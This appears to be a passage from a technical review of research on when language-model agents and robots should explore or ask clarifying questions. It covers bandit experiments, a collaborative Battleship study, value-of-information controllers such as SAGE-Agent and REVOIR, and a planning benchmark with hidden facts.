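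In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) use complete attempts at a task to calibrate when a robot asks for help. The robot predicts how far its next movement will be from an expert's, and asks if the prediction is above a threshold. They test many candidate thresholds on calibration tasks and keep those with so few failures that the true failure rate is very likely within the user's limit. From these, they choose the one that led to the fewest requests for help, a goal Ren and colleagues had suggested as future work. The method also counts failed movements as well as bad plans.

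With one of the three networks tested, the average success rate was 62.8% without help and 72.0% with an expert's help. When the robot asked equally often but at random moments, the rate was 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right moments. But the robot asked at 49% of its decision points. The expert was another trained network that could answer at any moment, whereas few people would put up with so many requests.

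A limit on failures still counts every failure equally, whether the robot drops a spoon or breaks a glass. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses a POMDP for a robot that explores partly unknown surroundings. The hidden state includes how skilled the human operator is and whether help would speed up the task. The robot learns from records of earlier runs how much reward to expect if it asks and if it carries on alone, whereas INVIGORATE uses a hand-built model. The robot's designers still have to define the reward.

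## Language models in exploration games: bandits and Battleship

The rules of a game define the reward, so games are a fairly clean test of how well a language model gathers information when the prompt explains everything except the facts the model has to find out.

The simplest of these games is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A player has a limited number of presses to spread across several buttons, each of which pays out with its own fixed probability. Each press may earn a reward, and it reveals something about that button only. The player has to balance exploring buttons that may be worse against exploiting the one that looks best so far.

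### Settling on a button too early

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main task, one button gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four did so 40% of the time. In each of 100 rounds, the model saw the history of its presses and chose a button. The study tried 32 prompt designs.

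A player can fail badly at this if it never explores, for example by pressing each button once and then always pressing the one with the best average. If the best button gives no reward on its first press and any other button does, the best button's average stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0, so the player never returns to the best one. This happens in 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or 35%, of games. Upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm, avoids this by adding a bonus to each button's average, usually √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of presses and n the number for that button. After 20 presses, a button with an average of 0.5 from 16 presses scores 1.11, and one with an average of 0.25 from 4 presses scores 1.47, so UCB presses the less-tested button.

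Rewards over 100 presses were too noisy to separate good players from bad ones, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted two kinds of failure instead. In a suffix failure, the model never presses the best button again after a certain point. In a uniform-like failure, it keeps pressing all the buttons about equally often. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 had a suffix failure in more than 60% of 20 longer runs.

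Only one combination of model and prompt explored well. It was GPT-4 given a prompt with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's average result and number of presses in place of the list of past results. The same prompt without the summary failed. GPT-4 could therefore explore if a program kept the statistics. Keeping them is easy for five buttons but much harder when the history consists of files and messages.

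Newer models still have this problem. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 (2025), GPT-4 and the small Qwen2.5-7B on passing arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, one of which was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models tended to pick the better agent in either almost every round of a run or almost none, while UCB usually came to choose it more often than the other.

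In this task, committing to one agent after the first few rounds is a mistake, because the model then never gets the evidence that could change its choice. A model that keeps trying both agents can still reasonably end up with the worse one, since even after 25 tries of each, the better agent has the better record only about three times in four. The loss is modest, as relying on the worse agent throughout gives 25 correct answers on average instead of 30.

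### Computing the right move and making another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes in Gemma 2, a 2024 family of open models, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They measured coverage, the share of buttons a model tries at least once. With 10 buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model covered 40% and the two larger ones 65%, and coverage stopped growing after about 10 presses. Without step-by-step reasoning, all three covered only about 25%. The models favored the best button among the few they had tried, which the researchers call greediness.

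Schmied and colleagues also found a frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whatever action appears most often in the prompt, even if its reward is low. To test this, they gave the models made-up histories in which one action recurred up to 100 times. With many repetitions, the smallest model chose that action 96% of the time, while the largest did so only 14% of the time and mostly acted greedily instead. They suspect that the bias comes from pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate text.

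Their third explanation is a gap between knowing what to do and doing it. They asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score, and then act on the result. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and pressed the best button it had tried so far 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 64%.) A model's correct explanation of why it should explore is therefore poor evidence that it will explore.

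A different experiment separates gathering evidence from using it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time while the others showed red or green equally often. The player tested buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the odd one out. Tests earned nothing, so only the final answer counted. One red result raises the probability that the tested button is the odd one out from 25% to 37.5%, and one green result lowers it to about 6%.

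The best strategy is to keep testing whichever available button is most likely to be the odd one, and it succeeds 67.8% of the time. To locate a player's mistakes, the researchers kept the player's tests but replaced its final answer with the best one those tests allowed. For example, a player that succeeds 50% of the time but would have succeeded 60% with the best final answers loses 10 percentage points by misusing its evidence and another 7.8 by gathering poor evidence.

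People succeeded about 61% of the time, and so did the best models, such as GPT-5 mini. Several models used their evidence at least as well as people, but every model chose worse tests than people did. Longer reasoning reduced the models' losses from misusing evidence by 10.9 points on average, but reduced their losses from poor testing by only 3.0 points. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote more reasoning about which button to test than about its final answer, so its poor testing doesn't seem to come from a lack of thought.

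Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose its tests almost regardless of what it had seen. The tested button was about 25% likely to be the odd one, no better than a random pick. With extended reasoning, that likelihood rose to 61% by the end of the longest games.

Models also make errors other than under-exploration. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated laboratory tests in which a high reading could mean a good candidate or just luck. Three of five models spent most of their budget re-testing candidates, while another trusted single readings in one of the settings. In that setting, every model made a worse final pick than a basic scripted strategy did. A list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing, which suggests that these models re-tested partly because they had run out of ideas for what to try next.

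### When the names of the options mislead

The options in a standard bandit have arbitrary names, but those an agent faces usually have meaningful ones, such as "old version" for a file. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested how names affect exploration in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The three options had average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the version without noise, trying each option once reveals which is best.

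The researchers measured regret, the reward a player misses by not always choosing the best option. It runs from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. UCB scored 0.15. When the options had random strings as names, Gemini matched this and Qwen came within 0.01, while OLMo scored at least 0.29. The researchers then labeled the worst option "Highest" and the best "Lowest". In the version that explicitly described a bandit problem, regret rose to 0.27 for Gemini and 0.79 for both Qwen and OLMo. When the task was to recommend clothes, OLMo's regret was 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option every time.

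Trying the option called "Highest" first is reasonable, since names are usually informative. With correct labels, Qwen and OLMo did better than UCB because they could skip exploration. Their mistake was to accept a poor reward without checking the alternatives. The models explored much more when rewards were negative, even when the differences between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues infer that the models compare rewards with a scale learned in training, on which 25 counts as acceptable and −75 does not.

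### Getting models to explore

The simplest and most effective remedy in Schmied and colleagues' experiments was to have a program try every button once before the model took over. The largest Gemma 2 then performed almost as well as UCB. They also trained the smallest model by reinforcement learning on the game's rewards, which raised its coverage by 12 points. Adding a bonus for each untried action during training raised coverage from 50% to 70%. Training the model to imitate UCB's play brought its regret to about UCB's level.

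Asking a model to explore may not be enough. Choi and colleagues gave ten agents, all copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one passage each. Only two of the passages held the evidence for a question, and each agent could consult one other agent per round. After five rounds, the share of correct answers rose from 15% to 23% when the prompt told the agents to balance exploration and exploitation, and to 31% when a program chose whom to consult and gave a bonus to less-tested agents.

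*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models still explored too little in three other kinds of task, and often did much worse than simple rules. The models improved when the researchers divided a fixed number of moves among several separate runs, although in theory this should not have helped. A likely explanation is that each run got stuck early, but in a different place. Poor exploration, however, sometimes lowered agents' success rate in *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which let them explore for up to 100 steps before they received a task.

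### Collaborative Battleship

A bandit player learns only by acting. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026) let the player ask questions as well. They adapted the board game Battleship for two partners, a captain and a spotter. Four ships, each two to five squares long, lie hidden on an 8 × 8 board. The captain sees only the revealed squares and on each turn either shoots at a square or asks a question. The spotter sees the whole board but may answer only yes or no. The captain has 40 shots and 15 questions, and the team wins if it sinks every ship.

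Forty-two people played 126 games in 21 pairs. Players earned 20 cents for each hit and lost 10 cents for each miss, and questions were free. On average, captains asked 8.2 questions and took 28.3 shots. Pairs that asked more questions tended to score higher.

The main score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the harmonic mean of the share of shots that hit and the share of ship squares the captain found. A captain who hits all 14 ship squares in 28 shots has shares of 50% and 100%, for a score of 0.67.

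The researchers measured the quality of questions by their expected information gain about the board. They assumed that 10% of answers were wrong. If p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, a question is worth:

gain = H(0.1 + 0.8p) − H(0.1)

A question with a 50% chance of a yes provides 0.531 bits of information on average, the most possible. It would provide 1 bit if answers were always correct. A question with a 25% chance of a yes provides 0.41 bits, about the same as the median human question. A question provides no information if the captain could already work out the answer.

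Using the expected gain avoids rewarding luck. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) instead measures how much each answer actually reduces uncertainty in a similar guessing game. Under that measure, a player who correctly guesses one of 16 equally likely candidates gains 4 bits, although the expected gain was only 0.34 bits. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses the expected gain in Twenty Questions, but divides it by the remaining uncertainty because later questions have less to remove.

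GPT-4o (2024), Llama 4 Scout (2025) and GPT-5 (2025) each played 54 games as captain on the boards that people had used, with GPT-5 as the spotter every time. The researchers also tested a program that asked no questions and always fired at the square most likely to hold a ship.

| Captain | Bits per question | Questions worth nothing | Questions per game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.24 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.37 |
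| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.35 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.72 |
| Program without questions | – | – | 0 | 0.61 |

The two weaker models used nearly all of their questions and still lost to people, partly because more than one question in seven could not give them any new information. Llama 4 Scout also tended to ask all its questions at the start, before any shots had shown where a question would be useful, while people and GPT-5 saved some for later.

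The last row of the table complicates the comparison with people, because the program did as well as the human pairs without asking any questions. Calculating precisely where to shoot can therefore replace about eight human questions.

Answering was also hard for some models. Grand and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 on 931 questions that human captains had asked. People had answered 92.5% of them correctly. Without extra help, GPT-4o mini scored 52.5%, little better than chance, while OpenAI's o3 matched people at 92.8%. When the models reasoned step by step and wrote a short Python program to work out each answer, accuracy rose by an average of 14.7 percentage points.

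### Choosing questions, shots and when to ask

Grand and colleagues then gave the captains an explicit belief. There are about a billion legal boards, too many to test every question on, so a program samples boards that fit the squares revealed so far. After each answer, it updates the boards' weights by Bayes' rule, again assuming that 10% of answers are wrong. Three additions use this belief:

- To choose a question, the language model proposes several, up to ten in the researchers' tests. A model translates each into Python code, the program runs it on the sampled boards to find the probability of a yes, and the captain asks the question with the highest expected information gain.
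- To choose a shot, the program adds up the weights of the boards that have a ship on each square, and fires at the square with the highest total.
- To decide between them, the program compares the chance of a hit now with the expected chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by 0.95. It asks if the second figure is higher.

Suppose the best square has a 40% chance of holding a ship. After the captain asks the best question, the best square would have a 70% chance if the answer is yes and a 30% chance if it is no. Both answers are equally likely, so the expected chance after asking is 50%. Multiplying this by the discount factor of 0.95 gives 47.5%, which is above 40%, so the captain asks. Later, the captain has hit part of a ship and has a 90% chance of hitting the next square. Even if a question would raise that to 94%, the discounted figure is 89.3%, which is below 90%, so the captain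 shoots.

The factor of 0.95 penalizes asking. The captain asks a question only if it would improve the chance of a hit by more than about 5% of its current value, and never asks when at least 95% sure of a hit. The rule looks only one step ahead, so it rejects questions that would help only with later shots. It also selects the question by information gain before checking whether the answer would improve the next shot, so it may overlook a less informative question that would improve that shot more.

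To compare captains, the researchers matched games played on the same board. The captain that sank all the ships in fewer shots won, with ties broken by score. The costs below are for the captain's model over all 54 games.

| Captain | Score | Beats people | Beats GPT-5 alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout alone | 0.37 | 8% | 0% | $1.20 |
| with chosen questions | 0.39 | 11% | 1% | $2.50 |
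| with chosen shots | 0.69 | 62% | 41% | $0.60 |
| with both | 0.74 | 78% | 59% | $1.85 |
| with all three additions | 0.76 | 83% | 67% | $1.44 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 20% | 4% | $35.06 |
| with all three additions | 0.78 | 82% | 67% | $50.82 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.72 | 74% | – | $143.83 |
| with chosen questions and shots | 0.72 | 76% | 52% | $278.52 |

With all three additions, Llama 4 Scout beat GPT-5 in two-thirds of comparisons at about 1% of the cost. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the additions it received, and Grand and colleagues suggest it may already do something similar internally. They didn't test GPT-5 with the rule for deciding when to ask, because of the expense.

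Better questions alone barely helped the weaker models. Llama 4 Scout's questions became almost twice as informative, but its score rose by only 0.03 because it still chose its own shots and made poor use of the answers. Adding the component that chose shots helped far more, but much of that improvement is possible without questions or a language model. The program that never asks questions scores 0.61, which closes about three-fifths of the gap between Llama 4 Scout alone and the full system.

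The rule for deciding when to ask spread Llama 4 Scout's questions over the game and raised its win rate against GPT-5 from 59% to 67%. It did not make Scout ask fewer questions. Both weaker models used almost all 15 questions with the rule, which makes sense because unused questions are worth nothing in this game.

Gains were similar in Guess Who?, where a player identifies a character by asking about features such as age and clothing. Selecting the questions and guesses raised the success rate from 30% to 72% for Llama 4 Scout and from 62% to 90% for GPT-4o.

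### From game boards to instructions

These results suggest that even a weak language model can ask good questions if a program tracks what is still possible and works out what each answer would change. Such a program can be written for Battleship because the rules determine every possible board, but nobody can write one that covers everything a user might mean by "clean up my desktop". If the list of possible meanings leaves out the right one, a precise calculation will favor a wrong one. Grand and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a way to generate possible states of the world, and suggest that a model could learn to write the code for this.

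The limit of 15 questions also means that a captain has to decide which questions to ask and when, but not whether a question is worth interrupting somebody for, which is the main difficulty with real users. People left almost half of their questions unused, and the score doesn't show whether they were too impatient or sensibly saving time. An agent that used all 15 questions might play very well but irritate the users it was meant to assist.

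Even yes-or-no answers depend on a shared understanding. About 41% of the human questions were vague or ambiguous, or relied on earlier moves or conversation. On these questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a spotter without extra help was 60%, compared with 73% on simple questions, while people stayed at about 92% on both. Robert Hawkins, a Stanford linguist not involved in the research, argues in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* that making good use of answers is a bigger obstacle for agents than calculating the best question.

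In one human game, the captain asked whether there was a ship "on or before c6 or d6". The spotter said yes, because a ship at A2 came before both. The captain had meant only rows C and D, fired there repeatedly, missed, and accused the spotter of lying. The Bayesian captain, which treats 10% of answers as wrong at random, would count this misunderstanding as one of them.

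## Computing the value of a question for a language-model agent

The Battleship captain relied on a program that sampled possible boards, but for tasks such as choosing a flight, Dong and colleagues' controller relies on the language model. The model estimates how likely each intent is, writes the candidate questions and simulates the user's answers. The controller uses these outputs to calculate each question's value.

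### The controller step by step

The designers supply the possible actions, the utility of each action under each intent, and the cost of a question. The controller then repeats these steps, up to a maximum number of questions:

1. The model assigns a probability to each possible intent, based on the conversation so far.
2. It proposes a few questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no. In the guessing games it proposes five.
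3. For each question and each intent, it predicts what a user with that intent would answer. The controller weights these predictions by the belief to get the probability of each answer.
4. For each possible answer, the controller adds the imagined exchange to the conversation, prompts the model for a new belief, and finds the best action under it.
5. From these results, the controller calculates each question's value of information and subtracts the cost of asking. If the best question has a positive result, the agent asks it. Otherwise it acts.

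Step 4 departs from Bayes' rule, which the robots used to update their beliefs, because the model gives a fresh estimate each time.

### Four tasks

Dong and his coauthors tested the controller with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. In the first task, the agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In the second, it diagnoses one of 15 diseases in patients taken from real medical conversations, for a reward of 10. The combined score for the tasks equals the total reward from ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus the penalty for asking questions.

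The third task gives the agent five of a user's past flight choices and asks it to pick the best of three new flights. The fourth adapts WebShop, a simulated online store, by removing details from the instructions, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" becomes "buy a t-shirt". GPT-4o scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the product the full instruction described.

The researchers compared the controller with four baselines. The first never asked questions, the second asked a fixed number, the third followed a prompt to ask when necessary, and the fourth asked until its stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several question counts for the second and several thresholds for the fourth, and used whichever did best in the comparison.

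In one pair of games with a penalty of 0.05, the agent with a 90% threshold stopped after nine medical questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The controller asked 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation. When the task was to guess an animal, the controller stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, while the threshold agent asked 17 before giving the same answer.

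Dong and colleagues report that the controller matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions, but they seem to count narrow losses as matches. Their detailed results cover 12 combinations of model, task and cost, and the controller trails slightly in three. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, for example, it scored 14.14 on the combined games, while an agent that always used its full allowance of questions scored 14.40.

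The controller did best at choosing flights. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, it earned a reward of 0.36 with 1.5 questions on average, matching an agent that always asked four. In the store, its advantage disappeared when the penalty was high. At 0.05 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 with the controller and 0.54 without asking anything.

### When questions get expensive

The researchers also varied the cost of a question in the combined games with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

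| Cost per question | Best tuned rival | Rival's score | Controller's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | never asking | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The exact margins are uncertain because the paper's detailed results give different figures for the same model and games. In those results, at a cost of 0.05, the controller scores 4.05 and its closest rival 3.79, a lead of only 0.26. Never asking scores 0.70 instead of 0, which would widen the controller's shortfall at a cost of 0.20.

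A controller that correctly calculated the value of its questions would not do worse on average than one that never asked, even if it looked only one step ahead, because it would ask only when it expected the answer to improve the decision by more than the penalty for asking. One-step lookahead normally makes an agent ask too little, as in the tiger problem, where it led the agent to walk away without listening. Unless the shortfall at 0.20 is due to chance, the controller must have overestimated the value of its questions.

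The detailed results suggest that this happened in the animal games. At a cost of 0.05 per question, Gemini asked an average of 4.2 questions per game and guessed 15% of the animals correctly, so its average score was 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06. Guessing at once would have scored 0.01. Gemini made up for this loss in the diagnosis games, where it asked seven questions per game and got half the diagnoses right, for an average of 4.65 after costs. GPT-4.1 used its questions better and averaged 0.17 per animal game.

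If an agent's best guess has probability p of being right, a yes-or-no answer can at most double its chance of guessing correctly, to 2p. This is because the agent can name only one candidate under either answer, and no candidate started with a probability above p. The question is therefore worth at most p times the reward. Without asking, both models guessed the animal correctly 1% of the time, so a calibrated agent should value its first question at about 0.01. In the alpaca game, the controller overestimated this value at 0.26.

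This mistake can offset the error of looking only one question ahead when the penalty for asking is small. An agent needs about seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions to find one animal among 100. At a penalty of 0.05 each, the questions subtract 0.35 from a reward of 1, so they are worth asking. A correct one-step calculation would value the first question at only 0.01, and the agent would not ask it. The inflated value of 0.26 exceeds the penalty, so the agent asks. At a penalty of 0.20, however, the agent would still ask, even though seven questions would subtract 1.40, more than the reward.

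### Where the overestimate may come from

One possible source of error is how the controller updates its beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs after each possible answer must average out to the original belief. A model that makes a fresh estimate after each answer may not satisfy this condition. Suppose it gives two intents probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and considers a question unrelated to either. If it raises the first intent to 0.7 after both a yes and a no, the controller values the useless question at a tenth of the reward.

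A model's overconfidence in its current guess can make it undervalue a question, and overconfidence in the beliefs it expects to hold after the answer can make it overvalue one. Dong and colleagues checked whether each model's most likely candidate was right as often as the model's stated probability implied. Both models were reasonably well calibrated in the animal games and less so in the diagnoses. This check can't explain why Gemini lost points on animals, because it doesn't test whether the beliefs the model forms after imagined answers are consistent with its current beliefs.

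A model may also be uncertain for reasons that the user cannot help with. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model, before each action, to rate its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in the action. On the scale for the request, 0 means that the goal specifies everything, and 0.5 means that it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference. Separate ratings could stop an agent from asking the user about a problem that the user didn't cause, but they are still the model's own estimates.

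### What the formula takes for granted

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune. It still needs a utility for every outcome and a penalty for every question, on the same scale. The rules of a guessing game supply the utilities, but when an agent books a real flight, somebody has to decide how many questions are worth asking to avoid a layover.

The method also needs a list of possible actions. That is easy with 15 diseases, but an agent asked to write a report can't list every report it might write. Restricting the answers to a fixed set makes the calculation in step 5 easy, but it leaves out replies such as "neither, actually I need to cancel". A constant cost treats the tenth question the same as the first, and a yes-or-no question the same as one the user has to look something up to answer. It was meant as a simple first approximation.

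One-step lookahead seems to have made GPT-4.1's controller ask too few questions with flights. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the controller asked 0.8 questions per choice and scored 0.25. With a penalty of 0.01, it asked 1.5 questions per choice, and it would have scored 0.28 if each question had carried the 0.05 penalty. Under the 0.05 penalty, then, the controller would have done better here by acting as if the penalty were lower.

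*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* relaxes several of these assumptions with a method called REVOIR. The model writes its own short list of possible intents, five in the question-answering tests, and scores how well each fits the conversation. It also proposes the actions and questions and simulates answers in free text.

REVOIR also considers that users can correct an agent after it acts. Suppose the agent's first answer has a 60% chance of being right, and correcting it takes the user as long as answering a clarifying question. Answering first then takes up the user's time in only 40% of cases, while asking first does so every time. Asking is better only if a wrong first answer does harm that a correction can't undo, or if the question would get more useful information than the correction.

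In tests on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the user could correct the agent's answer than when the first answer was final. When the first answer was final, a version that used information gain gave about equally good answers but asked more questions. In a household simulation, REVOIR satisfied about as many of the user's preferences as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. When REVOIR also saw examples of other users' preferences, it did about 6 points better than that agent.

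Longer reasoning did not have the same effect. GPT-5.4-mini (2026), prompted to reason and then choose whether to ask, asked very few clarifying questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. The researchers infer that it used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information.

Other language models simulated the users in these tests. In 72 of 89 cases, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer, so its behavior was plausible but far from perfect. The simulated user also doesn't get impatient, as a real person might.

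### Counting the ways to fill in a tool call

A tool call is more structured than a free-text answer. To book a hotel room, for example, an agent has to fill in a date, a room type and a number of guests, and the booking software defines which values are allowed. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses these definitions to calculate the belief instead of asking the model for probabilities.

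SAGE-Agent treats the correct tool call as the hidden state of a POMDP. The language model proposes candidate calls and marks the arguments it can't fill in. An argument with a known value gets a certainty of 1, an unknown one with n possible values gets 1/n, and an unknown one with unlimited possible values gets close to 0. The program multiplies these figures to get the certainty of the whole call.

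Suppose a user asks for a room "for Friday" but doesn't say which of two Fridays or which of four room types. There are eight possible calls, so the agent has a 1/8 chance of picking the right one. Asking about the room type would raise this to 1/2, and asking about the date would raise it to 1/4. The room-type question is therefore worth 0.375 and the date question 0.125, so SAGE-Agent asks about the room type first.

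A question's only penalty is 0.5 for each time the agent has already asked about the same argument. The agent stops asking when the best remaining score is below a tenth of its current certainty, when it is certain enough of one call, or when it reaches a limit on the number of questions. In the hotel example, it would go on to ask about the date, because the answer would raise its certainty from 1/2 to 1.

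This is a value-of-information rule in which every wrong call is equally bad. Suppose instead that a wrong date reduces the user's utility by 20 and a wrong room type reduces it by 1. A question about the date is then worth 0.5 × 20 = 10, and one about the room type 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. If each question reduces utility by 5, Dong and colleagues' controller should ask about the date and guess the room type, whereas SAGE-Agent asks about both, starting with the room type, which matters less.

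Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on requests to edit documents, control vehicles, trade stocks, book travel and manage files. In the ambiguous tasks, with GPT-4o as the model:

| Method | Correct tool calls | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with a tool for asking | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Agent with the allowed values in its prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

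The second row is the most useful comparison because that agent had the same information about the tools. Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from this information, while the calculation mainly reduces the number of questions, by almost half.

SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the user had specified everything. The researchers describe this as approaching the ideal of zero, but it is only 0.31 fewer than in the ambiguous tasks. One possible reason is that the first question about any argument carries no penalty. The agent's belief also doesn't account for what people usually want, so an argument with 50 possible values looks very uncertain even if almost everybody chooses the same one.

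The opposite error can also occur. If the language model fills in a missing date by itself, the program assigns that date a certainty of 1 and doesn't ask about it. Calculating the belief from the tool definitions avoids relying on the model's stated probabilities, but still requires the model to identify what is missing.

### Splitting the possible solutions evenly

For tasks without such definitions, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, have the model sample a set of solutions that fit the request so far, along with several candidate questions. The model then works out how each question would be answered if each solution were the right one, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

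They give the example of a request for a function that searches for an item in a list. The function might return true or false, the item's position, or every position where the item occurs. Suppose the model has written 20 programs, and 10 of them pass a certain test case. Asking the user whether that test is correct provides 1 bit of information, because the answer eliminates half of the programs. A test that 18 of them pass provides only 0.47 bits on average.

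The method treats all the sampled solutions as equally likely, which worked better than using the model's own probabilities. In a version of Twenty Questions, the researchers scored the model from 0 to 10 on how high it ranked the correct animal after ten questions. GPT-3.5 scored 6.2 with equal weights, 4.1 with its own probabilities, and 4.9 when it wrote a question without comparing alternatives. The researchers conclude that the model's probabilities were biased toward the wrong animals. But the 15 hidden animals included a pangolin and a manta ray, and the probabilities might have helped more with animals that people often think of.

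Another test of the method used 48 programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. The model could ask whether four test cases were correct, and a reference program supplied the answers. Choosing the tests by information gain raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 70.8% to 85.6%. The more capable GPT-4o-mini improved only from 79.6% to 81.5%. Test cases can also help a model write correct code when the request is already clear, so these figures don't measure the effect of clarification alone.

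Kobalczyk and colleagues assume that answers are truthful and that every question has the same cost, so cost doesn't affect which question the agent chooses. They leave for future work the decision of when to stop asking. Their rule also doesn't account for the stakes. In the hotel example, it selects the question about the room type, which provides 2 bits, over the question about the date, which provides 1.

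When Suri and colleagues adapted this method for tool calls, it asked 3.42 questions per ambiguous task, more than twice as many as SAGE-Agent, and got 45.6% of the calls right. However, the original method was designed to choose good questions, not to limit their number.

### Looking several questions ahead

*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier method that searches further ahead. The model proposes several questions, then further questions for each possible yes or no answer, which produces a tree of possible conversations. At each step, the model sorts the remaining candidates, such as diseases, into those that fit a yes and those that fit a no. The program rewards each question for its information gain, with an adjustment that favors even splits, and chooses the opening question with the highest expected reward over the whole tree.

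Searching further ahead can change which question a program asks first. Suppose a machine has eight equally likely faults. One question would split them four and four, but the best follow-up questions would split each group three and one, so the two answers together would provide 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 bits. Another question would split the faults three and five, with good follow-up questions for both groups. Its answer would provide only 0.95 bits, but the total after the follow-up would be 1.91. A program that looked one question ahead would choose the four-four split, while one that looked two ahead and added up the information gain would choose the three-five split.

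Hu and colleagues tested the method on Twenty Questions, simplified medical diagnosis and troubleshooting. It raised the success rate by an average of 38.1% compared with prompting the model directly, and needed fewer questions. Like Kobalczyk and her coauthors, they gave all the candidates equal weight at the start. Each conversation ended when the agent found the answer or ran out of turns, so the agent did not have to decide whether another question was worth the user's time.

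The search grows quickly with the number of questions the agent looks ahead. If the model proposes three questions at each point, the agent must evaluate three questions to look one ahead and 129 to look three ahead. A short search is less risky with information gain than with value of information, because information gain rewards partial progress, such as listening for the first time in the tiger problem.

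A planner that combined the deeper search with utilities could account for the stakes and the later questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* calls for efficient estimates of this kind. These estimates would depend on even more imagined answers and revised beliefs, so an inflated estimate like the one in the alpaca game could affect every branch of the search. Some planning tasks avoid this problem because a solver can compute the value of each hidden fact.

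## Planning tasks where only a person knows the missing facts

A language model can misjudge what a question is worth, and in most tasks nobody can check its judgment. Planning delivery routes, staff rosters and production schedules is an exception, because a solver can find the best plan with and without a given fact and compare the two. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *From Questions to Decisions* to build Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in which some facts are known only to a person.

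In each task, the agent receives a short request and a set of records, such as addresses, distances and vehicle capacities. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows current facts that are missing from the records, for example that a truck has broken down or a nurse's certificate has lapsed. The agent can question the operator, run a solver and submit a plan, which a program scores against the true conditions.

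The operator may send at most 15 messages and answers only questions about specific objects, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", not general ones such as "Any other constraints?"

### What a hidden fact is worth

A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. For a workable plan, the loss is how much worse its cost, distance or profit is than the best plan's, as a share of the best plan's figure, up to a maximum of 1. If the best route is 100 km long, a workable route of 110 km has a loss of 0.1.

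Let S be the hidden facts that the agent already knows, and h one that it doesn't. Let ℓ(x; S) be the loss of plan x if only the facts in S hold, and ℓ(x; S + h) its loss if h holds too. The value of h is its minimax regret:

Δ(h, S) = min over x of max{ℓ(x; S), ℓ(x; S + h)}

A plan's worst-case loss is the larger of its losses when the fact is true and when it is false. The regret is the smallest worst-case loss among the plans. If one plan is optimal in both cases, the regret is 0 and the agent doesn't need to know the fact. If no plan works in both cases, the regret is 1.

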